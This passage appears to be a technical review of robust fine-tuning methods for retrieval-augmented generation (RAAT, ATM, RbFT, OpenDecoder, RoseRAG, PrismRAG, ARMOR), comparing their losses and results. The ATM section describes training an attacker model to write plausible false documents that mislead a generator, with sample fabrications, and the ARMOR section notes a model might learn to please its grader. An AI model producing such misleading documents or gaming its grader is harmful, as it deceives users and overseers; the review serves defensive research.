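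With standard settings, this worst-group training barely helped on two of the three tasks. On the contradiction task, accuracy for the worst group was 66.4 per cent, against 65.7 per cent with ordinary training. The models had fitted nearly every training example in every group, so the worst group's loss was about as close to zero as the average loss, and minimising either had much the same effect. When the researchers stopped training early, accuracy for the worst group was 77.7 per cent with worst-group training and 66.0 per cent with ordinary training. A worst-case loss can therefore change the result only while the model's loss is still higher under some training conditions than others.

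### RAAT

Fang and colleagues designed RAAT to train a model on the worst of four document conditions. For the invented question about the International Olympic Committee, the four prompts would contain:

- the golden passage about Coubertin alone;
- the golden passage and the one about Lausanne (relevant noise);
- the golden passage and the one about octopuses (irrelevant noise);
- the golden passage and the one that names Brookes as the founder (counterfactual noise).

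The model computes the loss of the correct answer under each prompt. RAAT takes the largest of these losses, L_max, and adds a penalty for the gap between it and the smallest, L_min:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}_{\max} - \mathcal{L}_{\min})^2$$

The worst condition can differ between questions and change as the model learns. Sagawa and colleagues' method instead compares the average losses of whole groups. Fang and colleagues found that RAAT selected relevant and counterfactual noise most often. They added the gap penalty to stop the model from specialising in one type of noise.

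RAAT also gives the model a second task. A small additional layer uses the model's internal state to classify each prompt as one of the four conditions, and a classification loss, L_cls, penalises mistakes. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

All four conditions include the golden passage, so RAAT trains a model to pick the right passage out of two, but not to answer when retrieval has failed. RetRobust does train for that case, because many of its training passages lack the answer.

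### The variance penalty

A worst-case loss mostly ignores the conditions in between. The variance penalty uses all of them. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, introduced it under the name V-REx, for models that have to work in settings unlike those they trained in. If R₁ to R_m are a model's average losses in m training environments, the quantity to minimise is

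$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

With β at zero, this is ordinary training on all the environments. As β grows, keeping losses equal across environments matters more relative to keeping them low. Ding and colleagues adapted the formula to RAG by treating document conditions, such as golden or noisy retrieval, as the environments. The first version of their paper does not give the value of β, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

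Ding and colleagues call this method IRM, after invariant risk minimisation, but the original method imposes a different requirement. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a model trained on pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass, so the model can learn to recognise grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. If the link between cows and grass is stronger in one set of pictures than in another, that difference is a sign that the link is unreliable.

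Their method splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

Solving this exactly is hard, because checking the condition for each environment is an optimisation problem of its own. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) likewise notes that the set of predictors that meet the condition is difficult to characterise in general. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version that fixes the classifier at the number 1 and penalises its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the classifier changed slightly:

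$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the model's output would lower the loss in that environment.

Invariant risk minimisation allows a model to have a loss of 0.6 in one environment and 1.6 in another, provided that the same classifier is best in both. The variance penalty increases with that difference, even if the second environment is harder for any model. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method can't distinguish between a loss that is high because the model has learned too little and one that is high because no model could predict the data well, so it can make a model "equally bad" in every environment.

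For RAG, that weakness matters most when a condition contains no golden document. The question is then harder for any model that can't answer it without the document, and training may most easily equalise the losses by making the model worse when the answer is present. RAAT's gap penalty is less likely to do this, because all four of its prompts contain the answer.

The evidence for the variance penalty outside RAG is mixed. Krueger and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but the opposite label in the test. Accuracy was 68.7 per cent with the penalty and 17.1 per cent with ordinary training, although they tuned some of the compared methods on the test set. On four standard image benchmarks, where they did not tune on the test data, the penalty scored from 0.8 points below ordinary training to 0.5 points above it. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020),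 in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that the method lacked a theoretical justification, and proposed a slightly different penalty that they could justify.

### One example under both losses

The choice of loss can reverse a ranking, as in this example with two hypothetical models. Model A's loss depends heavily on the documents, while model B's is the same in every condition.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
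|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| With relevant noise | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| With counterfactual noise | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| RAAT's adaptive loss | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Variance | 0.157 | 0 |

Ordinary training on all four conditions favours A, which has the lower sum. RAAT's adaptive loss favours B, because the loss is 1.6 + 0.1 × (1.6 − 0.6)² = 1.7 for A and 1.2 for B, which has no gap. Without the gap penalty, B would still have the lower loss, at 1.2 compared with 1.6 for A.

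With the variance penalty, A's total is 4.5 + 0.157β and B's is 4.8, so B is the better model only when β exceeds about 1.9. If the software averages the four losses instead of adding them, this threshold falls to about 0.5.

Which model is more useful depends on the documents it receives. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.55 for each token of the correct answer, a loss of 1.2 to 0.30 and a loss of 1.6 to 0.20. B is therefore safer with counterfactual documents, but it gives the correct answer a much lower probability when it receives only the golden passage. If every prompt contained the golden passage, either alone or with counterfactual noise, A would have the lower average loss as long as fewer than 60 per cent of prompts included the noise.

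The losses would also change model A differently in the next training step. Each step follows a weighted combination of the gradients for the four conditions. The table shows the weights, scaled to add up to 1. A positive weight pushes the loss in that condition down, and a negative weight pushes it up.

| Condition | Ordinary training | RAAT's adaptive loss | Variance penalty, β = 2 | Variance penalty, β = 5 |
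|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| With relevant noise | 0.25 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| With counterfactual noise | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

RAAT mainly trains the model on the counterfactual prompt, and it slightly pushes up the loss on the prompt with the golden passage alone. The variance penalty spreads training more evenly across conditions, but once β exceeds about 3.8 it also pushes up the loss on the easiest one. Krueger and colleagues argue that such increases are sometimes necessary. In their experiment with coloured digits, the model had to give up a useful but unreliable clue. A golden passage is a reliable clue, so there is less reason to make a model worse at using it.

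The model uses the same parameters in every condition, and learning to answer with one set of documents usually helps with the others. The negative weights may therefore slow improvement in the easiest condition without reversing it.

### Where RAAT's gain came from

Fang and colleagues tested RAAT on RAG-Bench, a benchmark they built from NQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They retrieved ten passages for each question and kept only questions with at least two golden passages. This removed about half of the NQ test questions and left those on which the retriever had done well. They then drew 1,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each dataset, for totals of 4,500 and 3,000.

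They trained Llama-2-7B in several ways and tested every version under RAAT's four conditions. The table shows their F1 scores. The last two rows are for versions of RAAT, each with one component removed.

| Training method | Golden alone | With irrelevant | With relevant | With counterfactual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden passage only | 80.31 | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 | 76.50 |
| RetRobust mixture | 80.10 | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 | 77.41 |
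| Top two passages | 80.04 | 81.09 | 75.99 | 73.10 | 77.55 |
| All four conditions, ordinary loss | 85.47 | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 | 84.27 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 |
| RAAT without classification | 86.76 | 86.45 | 84.69 | 85.54 | 85.86 |
| RAAT without the gap penalty | 86.87 | 83.92 | 84.69 | 87.02 | 85.63 |

RAAT's average was 8.94 points higher than RetRobust's. Ordinary training on all four conditions, with no adversarial loss, accounted for 6.86 of those points (77 per cent), and RAAT's special losses added the other 2.08.

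Even the larger part of the improvement comes only partly from resistance to noise. Training on all four conditions beat RetRobust by 7.79 points in the hardest condition, counterfactual noise, and by 5.37 points in the easiest, where the test prompt contained only the golden passage. About two thirds of the 7.79-point advantage therefore appeared even with no noise to resist.

The amount of training is a likely reason. Training on all four conditions turns 4,500 questions into 18,000 examples, while RetRobust uses one example per question. If both methods ran for the same number of passes over the data, the model trained on all four conditions had four times as much training in finding an answer in a passage and stating it briefly. Training a RetRobust model for four times as long would have separated the effect of extra training from the effect of varied noise, but Fang and colleagues did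 not do this.

Comparing RAAT with ordinary training on the four conditions is fairer, because both use the same prompts. RAAT scored 1.53 to 3.04 points higher across the four conditions, with the largest lead under counterfactual noise. One would expect this from a loss that concentrates on the hardest cases.

It is less clear which part of RAAT produced this lead, because the differences between versions are small and Fang and colleagues report a single score for each. Removing the classification task lowered average F1 by 0.49 points and average EM by 0.52 points, which is about 16 of the 3,000 questions in each condition. Removing the gap penalty lowered average F1 by 0.72 points. If the effects simply add up, choosing the largest loss contributed the remaining 0.87 F1 points.

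Removing the gap penalty lowered the score with irrelevant noise by 2.88 points but raised the score with counterfactual noise by 0.73. This may be because the model specialises in the harder kinds of noise without the penalty. But the penalty pushes down only the largest of the four losses, which seldom belongs to the prompt with irrelevant noise, so it is unclear how the penalty improves the score with that noise.

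RAAT scored surprisingly well with counterfactual noise, only 0.86 points lower than with the golden passage alone, even though the prompt contained one passage with the right answer and another with a wrong one. The model may have relied on what it already knew, or it may have learned to spot the doctored passages. Fang and colleagues swapped in wrong names in both the training and test sets, which can leave odd sentences behind. When they plotted the trained model's internal states, prompts with counterfactual noise lay far from the other three kinds, which were close together. The plot fits either explanation, and a test with false passages from another source would help to decide between them.

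### ATM

*ATM* (Adversarial Tuning Multi-agent system; Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaces RAAT's fixed list of noise types with a language model that learns to write misleading documents. This attacker is a 7B Mistral model, and the generator, which answers the questions, is Llama-2-7B. The generator first learns, through ordinary training, to answer questions with several documents, one or none, and to pick out the document that contains the answer. It then goes through several adversarial rounds.

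At the start of a round, the attacker receives a question, a top-ranked document, and an instruction to write a document in a similar style that contains false information. It writes several of these for each question. The generator then reads each false document separately, and the software calculates the generator's perplexity on the correct answer.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is high when the generator gives the correct answer a low probability. In the earlier hypothetical example, the passage that misled the model produced a loss of 0.32, or a perplexity of 1.38. A fabrication that left the loss at 0.05 would have a perplexity of 1.05 and would be a weaker attack.

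For each question, the fabrications with the highest and lowest perplexity form a pair, d_win and d_lose. The attacker learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, a method that makes one text more probable relative to another. With A for the attacker, A_ref for its original version and γ for a constant that sets how strongly the method holds the attacker to that version, the loss is

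$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\gamma \log \frac{A(d_{\text{win}} \mid q, D)}{A_{\text{ref}}(d_{\text{win}} \mid q, D)} - \gamma \log \frac{A(d_{\text{lose}} \mid q, D)}{A_{\text{ref}}(d_{\text{lose}} \mid q, D)}\right)$$

The generator's turn comes next. The software adds the fabrications to the retrieved documents D and shuffles them, which produces an attacked list D′. The generator trains on the loss

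$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MITO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid q, D') + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\Big[P(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, D)\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, D')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the attacked list. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the generator's next-token probabilities change when the attacked list replaces the original one. Zhu and colleagues set the second term's weight, α, to 0.2.

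Suppose the generator gives "Pierre" a probability of 0.9 with the original documents and 0.4 with the attacked list. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.55$$

With α at 0.2, this term adds 0.11 to the ordinary loss of 0.92 for that token. Reducing one term usually reduces the other, since both fall as the probability of "Pierre" given the attacked list rises towards 0.9.

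Zhu and colleagues illustrate the attacker's progress with a question about which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*. The correct answer is Padmé Amidala. In the first round, the attacker wrote that Portman had played Amidala but made up rumours of a second, secret role. Later it gave wrong names, including "Sabrina O'Malley" and the misspelling "Padmé Amidicla". Because the reward measures only how improbable the exact correct answer becomes, a misspelling can earn a high reward without giving a reader a seriously false belief.

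### What ATM gained

Zhu and colleagues tested the generator with ten documents per question, five retrieved and five fabricated by Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model than the attacker. The table shows EM after each adversarial round. The last column gives the best score from three rounds without the divergence term.

| Question set | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best round with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
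| NQ | 46.26 | 49.53 | 54.21 | 53.74 | 48.06 |
| TriviaQA | 57.81 | 57.83 | 59.77 | 58.15 | 58.79 |
| WebQuestions | 44.93 | 46.51 | 47.28 | 47.35 | 45.52 |
| PopQA (not used in training) | 34.09 | 42.06 | 37.62 | 40.15 | – |

On NQ, two rounds raised EM by 7.95 points, and the third brought no further gain. The improvements on TriviaQA and WebQuestions were only about 2 points. On PopQA, the first round helped most and the second reversed more than half of that gain, so additional rounds did not reliably improve results on a new question set.

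On NQ, the divergence term accounts for about three quarters of the gain, since training on fabrications without it raised EM by at most 1.80 points. By contrast, data produced about three quarters of RAAT's improvement over RetRobust. On the other two datasets in the comparison, the divergence term added only 1 to 2 points. The term also needs careful tuning. When Zhu and colleagues raised α to 0.5, EM on NQ fell in every round and ended at 41.70, well below where it started.

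The fabrications were still necessary to improve the generator. In a one-round test on NQ, its F1 was 58.90 after training with the full attack, 56.68 without shuffling, and 54.39 with shuffling but no fabrications. The last score was slightly below the 55.73 that the generator had achieved before the adversarial rounds began.

It is less certain that the attacker needed training. In each round of the published algorithm, the generator trains on fabrications that the attacker wrote before its own update. The gain in round 1 therefore came from using an untrained attacker, and round 2 was the first to use a trained one. The larger NQ gain in round 2 may reflect the attacker's training, but a second round with the untrained attacker might also have helped, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

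The more recent *GPT-Red* (2026) did make such a comparison, for a different kind of attack. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker.

ATM's advantage also depended on which model wrote the fabrications. When Llama-3-70B wrote the test fabrications, three rounds of adversarial training raised EM on NQ from 41.36 to 46.34, a smaller gain than before. RetRobust scored 49.14 on the same test, but it has 13 billion parameters, while ATM's generator has 7 billion. When few of the ten documents were fabricated, ATM performed about as well as the competing methods. Its benefit is therefore clearest when a large share of the documents is false, which is unusual for a system that searches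 Wikipedia.

Zhu and colleagues also compared ATM with a RAAT model on their main test. After two rounds, ATM scored 6.15 EM points higher on NQ and 2.20 higher on WebQuestions, but RAAT scored 0.87 higher on TriviaQA. These are complete systems that differ in their training documents and prompts as well as their losses. The test also favours ATM because it included documents written by a language model, and RAAT's training did not.

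### Computation and model size

RAAT processes about four times as much text per question as training on a single prompt. Fang and colleagues made two passes over their 4,500 questions, for a total of 9,000 parameter updates and 36,000 prompts, using four 80 GB A100 GPUs. Ordinary training on all four conditions processes the same number of prompts, so RAAT's extra 2.08 points of F1 require little additional computation. Most of the extra work is in preparing the data, since someone has to identify golden passages and create the counterfactual ones.

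ATM requires more computation. In every round, the attacker writes several documents per question, the generator scores each one, and then both 7B models are trained. The generator must also process both the original and the attacked document lists to calculate the divergence. Zhu and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs and list the relatively long training time as a limitation. Neither team reports how many hours its training took.

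This extra work happens only during training, and the finished generator answers questions as fast as any other model of its size. But a developer who switches to a newer model has to repeat the work, so the methods remain worthwhile only if newer models still benefit. Researchers still use these methods. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) adopts ATM's alternating training as part of a larger search system, and *Stable-RAG* (2026) treats RetRobust, RAAT and ATM as standard baselines.

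The original RAAT and ATM experiments give no direct evidence on how the benefit changes with model size, because both teams trained only 7B generators. Ding and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly applied robust training to small or weak models, which they describe as having fewer than 7 billion parameters. RAAT and ATM fall just outside that range, and RetRobust used a 13B model, but none of the three methods had been tested on a much larger one. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, the variance penalty had the highest average score on Llama-2-7B but scored lower than simple top-1 training on Llama-3-8B.

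## Does teaching a model to judge its documents add more?

RAAT also trains its model to classify the noise in the prompt, but this added only half a point of F1. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 make judging documents or reasoning about them a larger part of training. All five beat their most comparable plain baseline, but only RbFT's baseline was clearly trained on the same documents as the method itself. In the RbFT experiments, learning to judge documents added 2.4 to 5.7 points of EM to models with 3 billion parameters. The other four methods' gains may also come from changes in document order, written reasoning or the amount of training.

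### Labels and weights for documents

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on two tasks at once. Each prompt contains a question and five documents, some of them replaced with bad ones. In the detection task, the model labels every document as helpful, on topic but unhelpful, irrelevant or false. In the answering task, it writes the correct answer despite the bad documents. Both tasks use the ordinary training loss, so the correct labels are the only new signal.

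Relevant noise came from search results ranked below 50th, and irrelevant noise came from anywhere in the collection. For counterfactual noise, Llama-3.2-3B generated a wrong answer and rewrote the retrieved passages to fit it.

The main comparison includes no model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but a second experiment trains each task separately for the same number of steps. The table shows average EM on NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with a mixture of the three kinds of noise.

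| Model | Documents replaced at test time | Untrained | Answering only | Detection, plus answering from unaltered documents | RbFT (both tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 43.8 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 36.8 | 39.2 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | 11.4 | 29.5 | 25.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 41.8 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 34.2 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 40.6 |
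| Qwen2.5-3B | All | 11.0 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 24.0 |

The fair comparison is between RbFT and training on answering alone, since both use damaged document lists. When every test document was bad, training on answering alone produced 88 per cent of Llama's improvement and 78 per cent of Qwen's. Detection training accounted for a larger share when most documents were intact. With 40 per cent replaced, it added 5.2 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen, more than half of each model's total improvement.

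When no documents were replaced, the models trained on both detection and answering from unaltered documents scored highest. Much of this gain may come from the practice in answering. Tu and colleagues did not train a model on answering from unaltered documents alone, so the result does not show that detection caused the gain.

RbFT's scores may also overstate its resistance to false documents. The trained Llama model scored 33.8 when every document was counterfactual and 28.2 when every document was irrelevant, so the false passages evidently still contained useful clues. For example, one question asks for the home city of the group that took over the Roden Brothers company in 1953. The doctored passages point to Toronto but still name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, so a model that knows where that firm was based can answer "Montreal". An attacker who wrote a passage from scratch could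 leave out such clues.

Mo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, give the model a judgement of each document instead of teaching it to make one. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token influences the next. OpenDecoder multiplies the raw attention scores by a matrix S of document weights:

$$\operatorname{Attn} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{S \cdot QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

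Here QKᵀ/√d_k gives the raw scores and V holds the information that attention passes on. A document's weight combines the retriever's score with half the score from a language model that ranks documents and half the score from a model that predicts search quality. The software scales the weights so that the best document has a weight of 1, and the question and instructions also have a weight of 1.

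Suppose two words from different documents both have a raw score of 2 and so get equal attention. If one document has a weight of 1 and the other 0.5, the scores become 2 and 1, and the attention splits 73 to 27 per cent. But a weight of 0.5 also raises a raw score of −2 to −1, which gives that word more attention, so the model has to learn to use the weights sensibly during fine-tuning.

In training, the model receives the top five retrieved documents, three lower-ranked ones, and two unrelated ones, in random order. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's average F1 across five question sets. Mo and colleagues trained the RbFT baseline themselves.

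| Ten test documents | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | RbFT | OpenDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 17.4 | 29.7 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Search results with two unrelated documents | 14.6 | 30.0 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| All unrelated | 5.6 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 27.7 |

Much of the jump from no training to plain fine-tuning probably reflects shorter answers. The paper's "exact match" scores are often higher than F1, which is impossible under the usual definitions, so they probably count as correct any response that contains the reference answer. On ordinary search results, plain fine-tuning lowered that score from 29.2 to 28.2, while F1, which penalizes extra words, rose by 12 points.

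OpenDecoder's own advantage is harder to interpret because Mo and colleagues do not state whether they trained the plain baseline on shuffled lists. In a separate experiment, OpenDecoder averaged 30.1 when the training documents stayed in their original order, about the same as plain fine-tuning. Shuffling them raised the average to 33.7, and adding unrelated documents raised it only to 34.2. Shuffling might therefore explain most of the 4.1-point lead on noisy lists. But in another experiment, adding the retriever's scores to plain fine-tuning, apparently without shuffling, raised F1 by 2 to 3 points. These results are hard to reconcile without a plain model trained on the same shuffled lists.

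### Explanations and plans

A model can also judge its documents in writing before it answers. *RoseRAG* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains three small models to do this: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. It trains the generator on pairs of responses, unlike ATM, which trains its attacker on pairs of documents.

To create the preferred response, the model receives the question, the retrieved documents, the correct answer and a warning that some documents may be unrelated, then explains how to reach the answer. The procedure keeps the explanation only if the model can then use it to answer correctly. The model writes the rejected response from the documents without the correct answer. The published procedure does not check that this response is wrong, so some pairs may only teach the model to prefer one style of explanation.

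From several candidates, RoseRAG selects the preferred response that the model finds least probable and the rejected one that it finds most probable. With y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one and κ for a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \kappa \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

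The first term is the ordinary training loss on the preferred response. The second term increases as the rejected response becomes more likely relative to the preferred one. For example, if the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, the second term is 1.61κ. If training changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.25, the second term falls to 0.41κ.

The nearest trained baseline is InstructRAG, which uses ordinary fine-tuning on explanations. On 500 HotpotQA questions, RoseRAG beat InstructRAG by 4.6 EM points with the 1B model, 3.6 with the 1.5B model and 4.4 with the 2B model.

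The choice of pairs seems to matter more than the preference loss. Liu and colleagues' 1.5B model scored 34.8 when they selected pairs and 30.6 when they didn't, which is slightly below InstructRAG's 31.2. They also report that removing the preference term lowered the score, but they show this only in a chart. The version without that term is the closest to a plain baseline, because it trains only on the preferred explanations.

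*PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, and combines subtle distractors with planned reasoning. A language model makes each distractor by changing the names, places or dates in a golden passage, and rewords the question so that both passages seem to answer it. In an invented example, a user in Athens asks who won this year's marathon. The golden passage reports this year's race, and the distractor is nearly identical but has last year's date and a different winner. The model must use the date to choose between them. In response to a second prompt, a language model rates each distractor from 1 to 5, and the researchers use only those that score at least 4.

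For planned reasoning, the model learns to list the steps, carry them out and then answer. A language model grades the reasoning and the answer, and the system tries up to ten times to produce an example that passes. The final training set has 2,589 distractor examples and 7,753 planning examples.

Kachuee and colleagues measured factuality on 12 benchmarks as the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of false ones. Declining to answer counted as zero. The model averaged 78.4 before fine-tuning, 73.1 after plain fine-tuning and 83.8 with PrismRAG.

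PrismRAG beats plain fine-tuning by 10.7 points, but half of that gap is there because plain fine-tuning made the model worse. On HotpotQA, plain fine-tuning lowered the score from 93 to 63. The plain version was trained only on final answers, which may have taught the model to skip reasoning steps that it previously wrote out. The comparison therefore measures the effect of training on written reasoning as well as on distractors. PrismRAG also scored below the model before fine-tuning on HotpotQA, with 89 against 93, and on FinQA's financial questions, with 71 against 83.

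A version of RAFT trained on the same source material is a closer comparison for PrismRAG, because it also uses distractors and written reasoning. It averaged 80.9, which reduces PrismRAG's lead to 2.9 points. On CRAG, a benchmark of 643 questions with web pages, the untrained model scored 34.2 and the full method scored 39.2. Versions with only one component scored 36.1 and 37.0. The table's labels and the text seem inconsistent about which version used distractors, but either way the distractors contributed only part of the gain. Kachuee and colleagues report that the method is being deployed in production.

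### One training step with rewards

*ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Before this, supervised training on about 5,000 questions teaches the model to split a question into parts, decide whether to search, label each retrieved document and answer each part. Reinforcement learning then runs for 857 rounds, each with ten questions and two responses per question.

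Each round rewards one of three skills:

- **Deciding whether to search.** If the model can't answer correctly by itself, searching earns 1 and not searching earns −1. If it can, searching earns −0.5 and not searching earns 0.5.
- **Labelling documents.** The reward depends on the margin m between the probability of the correct label and that of the most probable wrong label. It equals tanh(6m), so a correct label at 0.6 and a wrong one at 0.3 earn 0.95.
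- **Answering.** GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 5, and the software rescales the grade to between −1 and 1.

The following example of a round that rewards answering uses a question from the paper, "When was Ole Rynning's father born?" The probabilities and batch statistics are invented.

1. **Noisy documents.** The model works out that the father is Jens Rynning and searches for his date of birth. One passage gives it as 30 May 1778. Another gives the son's, 4 April 1809.
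2. **Sampled answers.** One response gives the correct date and the other gives the son's.
3. **Rewards.** GPT-5 grades the answers 5 and 0, which become rewards of 1 and −1.
4. **Comparison with the batch.** Suppose that answers to all ten questions have a mean reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage A of 1.0 and the wrong one −1.5. A separate reward for following the required format adds to these values, but here it is the same for every response and has no effect.
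5. **Update.** For each token of the answer, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, A\big)$$

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If "1778" had a probability of 0.5, the model gains from raising it to 0.64 but no further. If "1809" had a probability of 0.3, the model gains from lowering it to 0.24. These limits prevent a few responses from changing the model too much at once.

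A common alternative, group relative policy optimisation, compares only responses to the same question. If both responses were correct, neither would have an advantage and the model would learn nothing from them. Comparing across the batch avoids this, but it also gives credit for answering easy questions.

After the update, a scheduler selects the next skill. It is more likely to select a skill whose reward on validation questions has moved far from its previous best, in either direction. The chances change gradually. For example, if the three skills start with equal chances and the reward for answering rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the published formula increases the chance of selecting answering again from 33.3 to 33.6 per cent.

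On three sets of multi-step questions, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-1.7B's average correctness from 52.2 after the warm-up to 63.9. GPT-5 graded both the training and the test answers, so the model could have learned to write answers that GPT-5 scores highly even when they are wrong. But F1 rose by a similar 12 points, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the scheduler or the batch comparison, reached only 52.1, no better than the warm-up. It improved results on the two question sets used in training but lowered correctness by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, which the model had not trained on. Choosing skills at random while keeping the batch comparison gave 48.1, which is surprisingly low, since a random choice would still train each skill in about 286 rounds.

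Wang and colleagues did not compare ARMOR with plain fine-tuning on all of ARMOR's training questions. The warm-up model is the closest available comparison, but it was trained on fewer than half as many questions as the finished model. ARMOR's lead over two other reinforcement-learning methods is also hard to interpret, because those models started without the warm-up.

### Gains by model size

The table compares each method with its nearest plain baseline. The gains do not fall steadily as models get larger, but the scores and baselines differ too much for this to be evidence against Ding and colleagues' finding. In their OpenDecoder experiments, Mo and colleagues report a clearer advantage for larger models.

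| Method | Model size | Nearest plain baseline | Score | Gain in points | Same training documents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbFT | 3B (Llama), 3B (Qwen) | Answering task only | EM, 40% of documents replaced | 5.2, 3.5 | Yes |
| OpenDecoder | 3B | Plain fine-tuning | F1, two unrelated documents | 4.1 | Not stated |
| RoseRAG | 1B, 1.5B, 2B | InstructRAG | EM on HotpotQA | 4.6, 3.6, 4.4 | Not stated; different explanations |
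| PrismRAG | 70B | Final answers only | Factuality | 10.7 | Same source material; distractors not stated |
| ARMOR (Qwen3) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | Supervised warm-up | Correctness | 16.3, 11.7, 14.2 | No, fewer questions |
| ARMOR (Llama-3.2) | 1B, 3B | Supervised warm-up | Correctness | 4.9, 12.9 | No, fewer questions |

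## Do larger models gain less?

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the average F1 scores of six training methods were up to 6.2 points apart on Llama-2-7B but only 2.4 points apart on Llama-3-8B. The two models are almost the same size, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of a newer release. Measuring the effect of size requires several models from one release. In the first version of their paper, Ding and colleagues included one such series, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The choice of training documents made a large difference to the smallest model but little to models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

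### The Qwen2.5 series

Ding and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 models with four of the recipes described earlier: the RetRobust mixture, top-1 documents, golden documents with a fallback, and random documents from the question's own search results. The table shows the lowest and highest EM at each size, and the gap between them as a percentage of the lowest score.

| Size | HotpotQA, lowest | HotpotQA, highest | Gap | NQ, lowest | NQ, highest | Gap |
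|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.69 (RetRobust) | 19.11 (golden) | 8.0% | 16.27 (random) | 19.32 (golden) | 18.7% |
| 1.5B | 23.35 (RetRobust) | 24.08 (top-1) | 3.1% | 24.63 (random) | 25.61 (golden) | 4.0% |
| 3B | 26.17 (top-1 and golden) | 26.29 (RetRobust) | 0.5% | 29.34 (random) | 30.08 (golden) | 2.5% |
| 7B | 30.24 (top-1) | 30.47 (RetRobust) | 0.8% | 33.77 (golden) | 34.72 (top-1) | 2.8% |
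| 32B | 33.68 (golden) | 34.47 (top-1) | 2.3% | 35.29 (golden) | 36.09 (random) | 2.3% |
| 72B | 36.73 (golden) | 37.52 (top-1) | 2.2% | 38.86 (golden) | 39.99 (RetRobust) | 2.9% |

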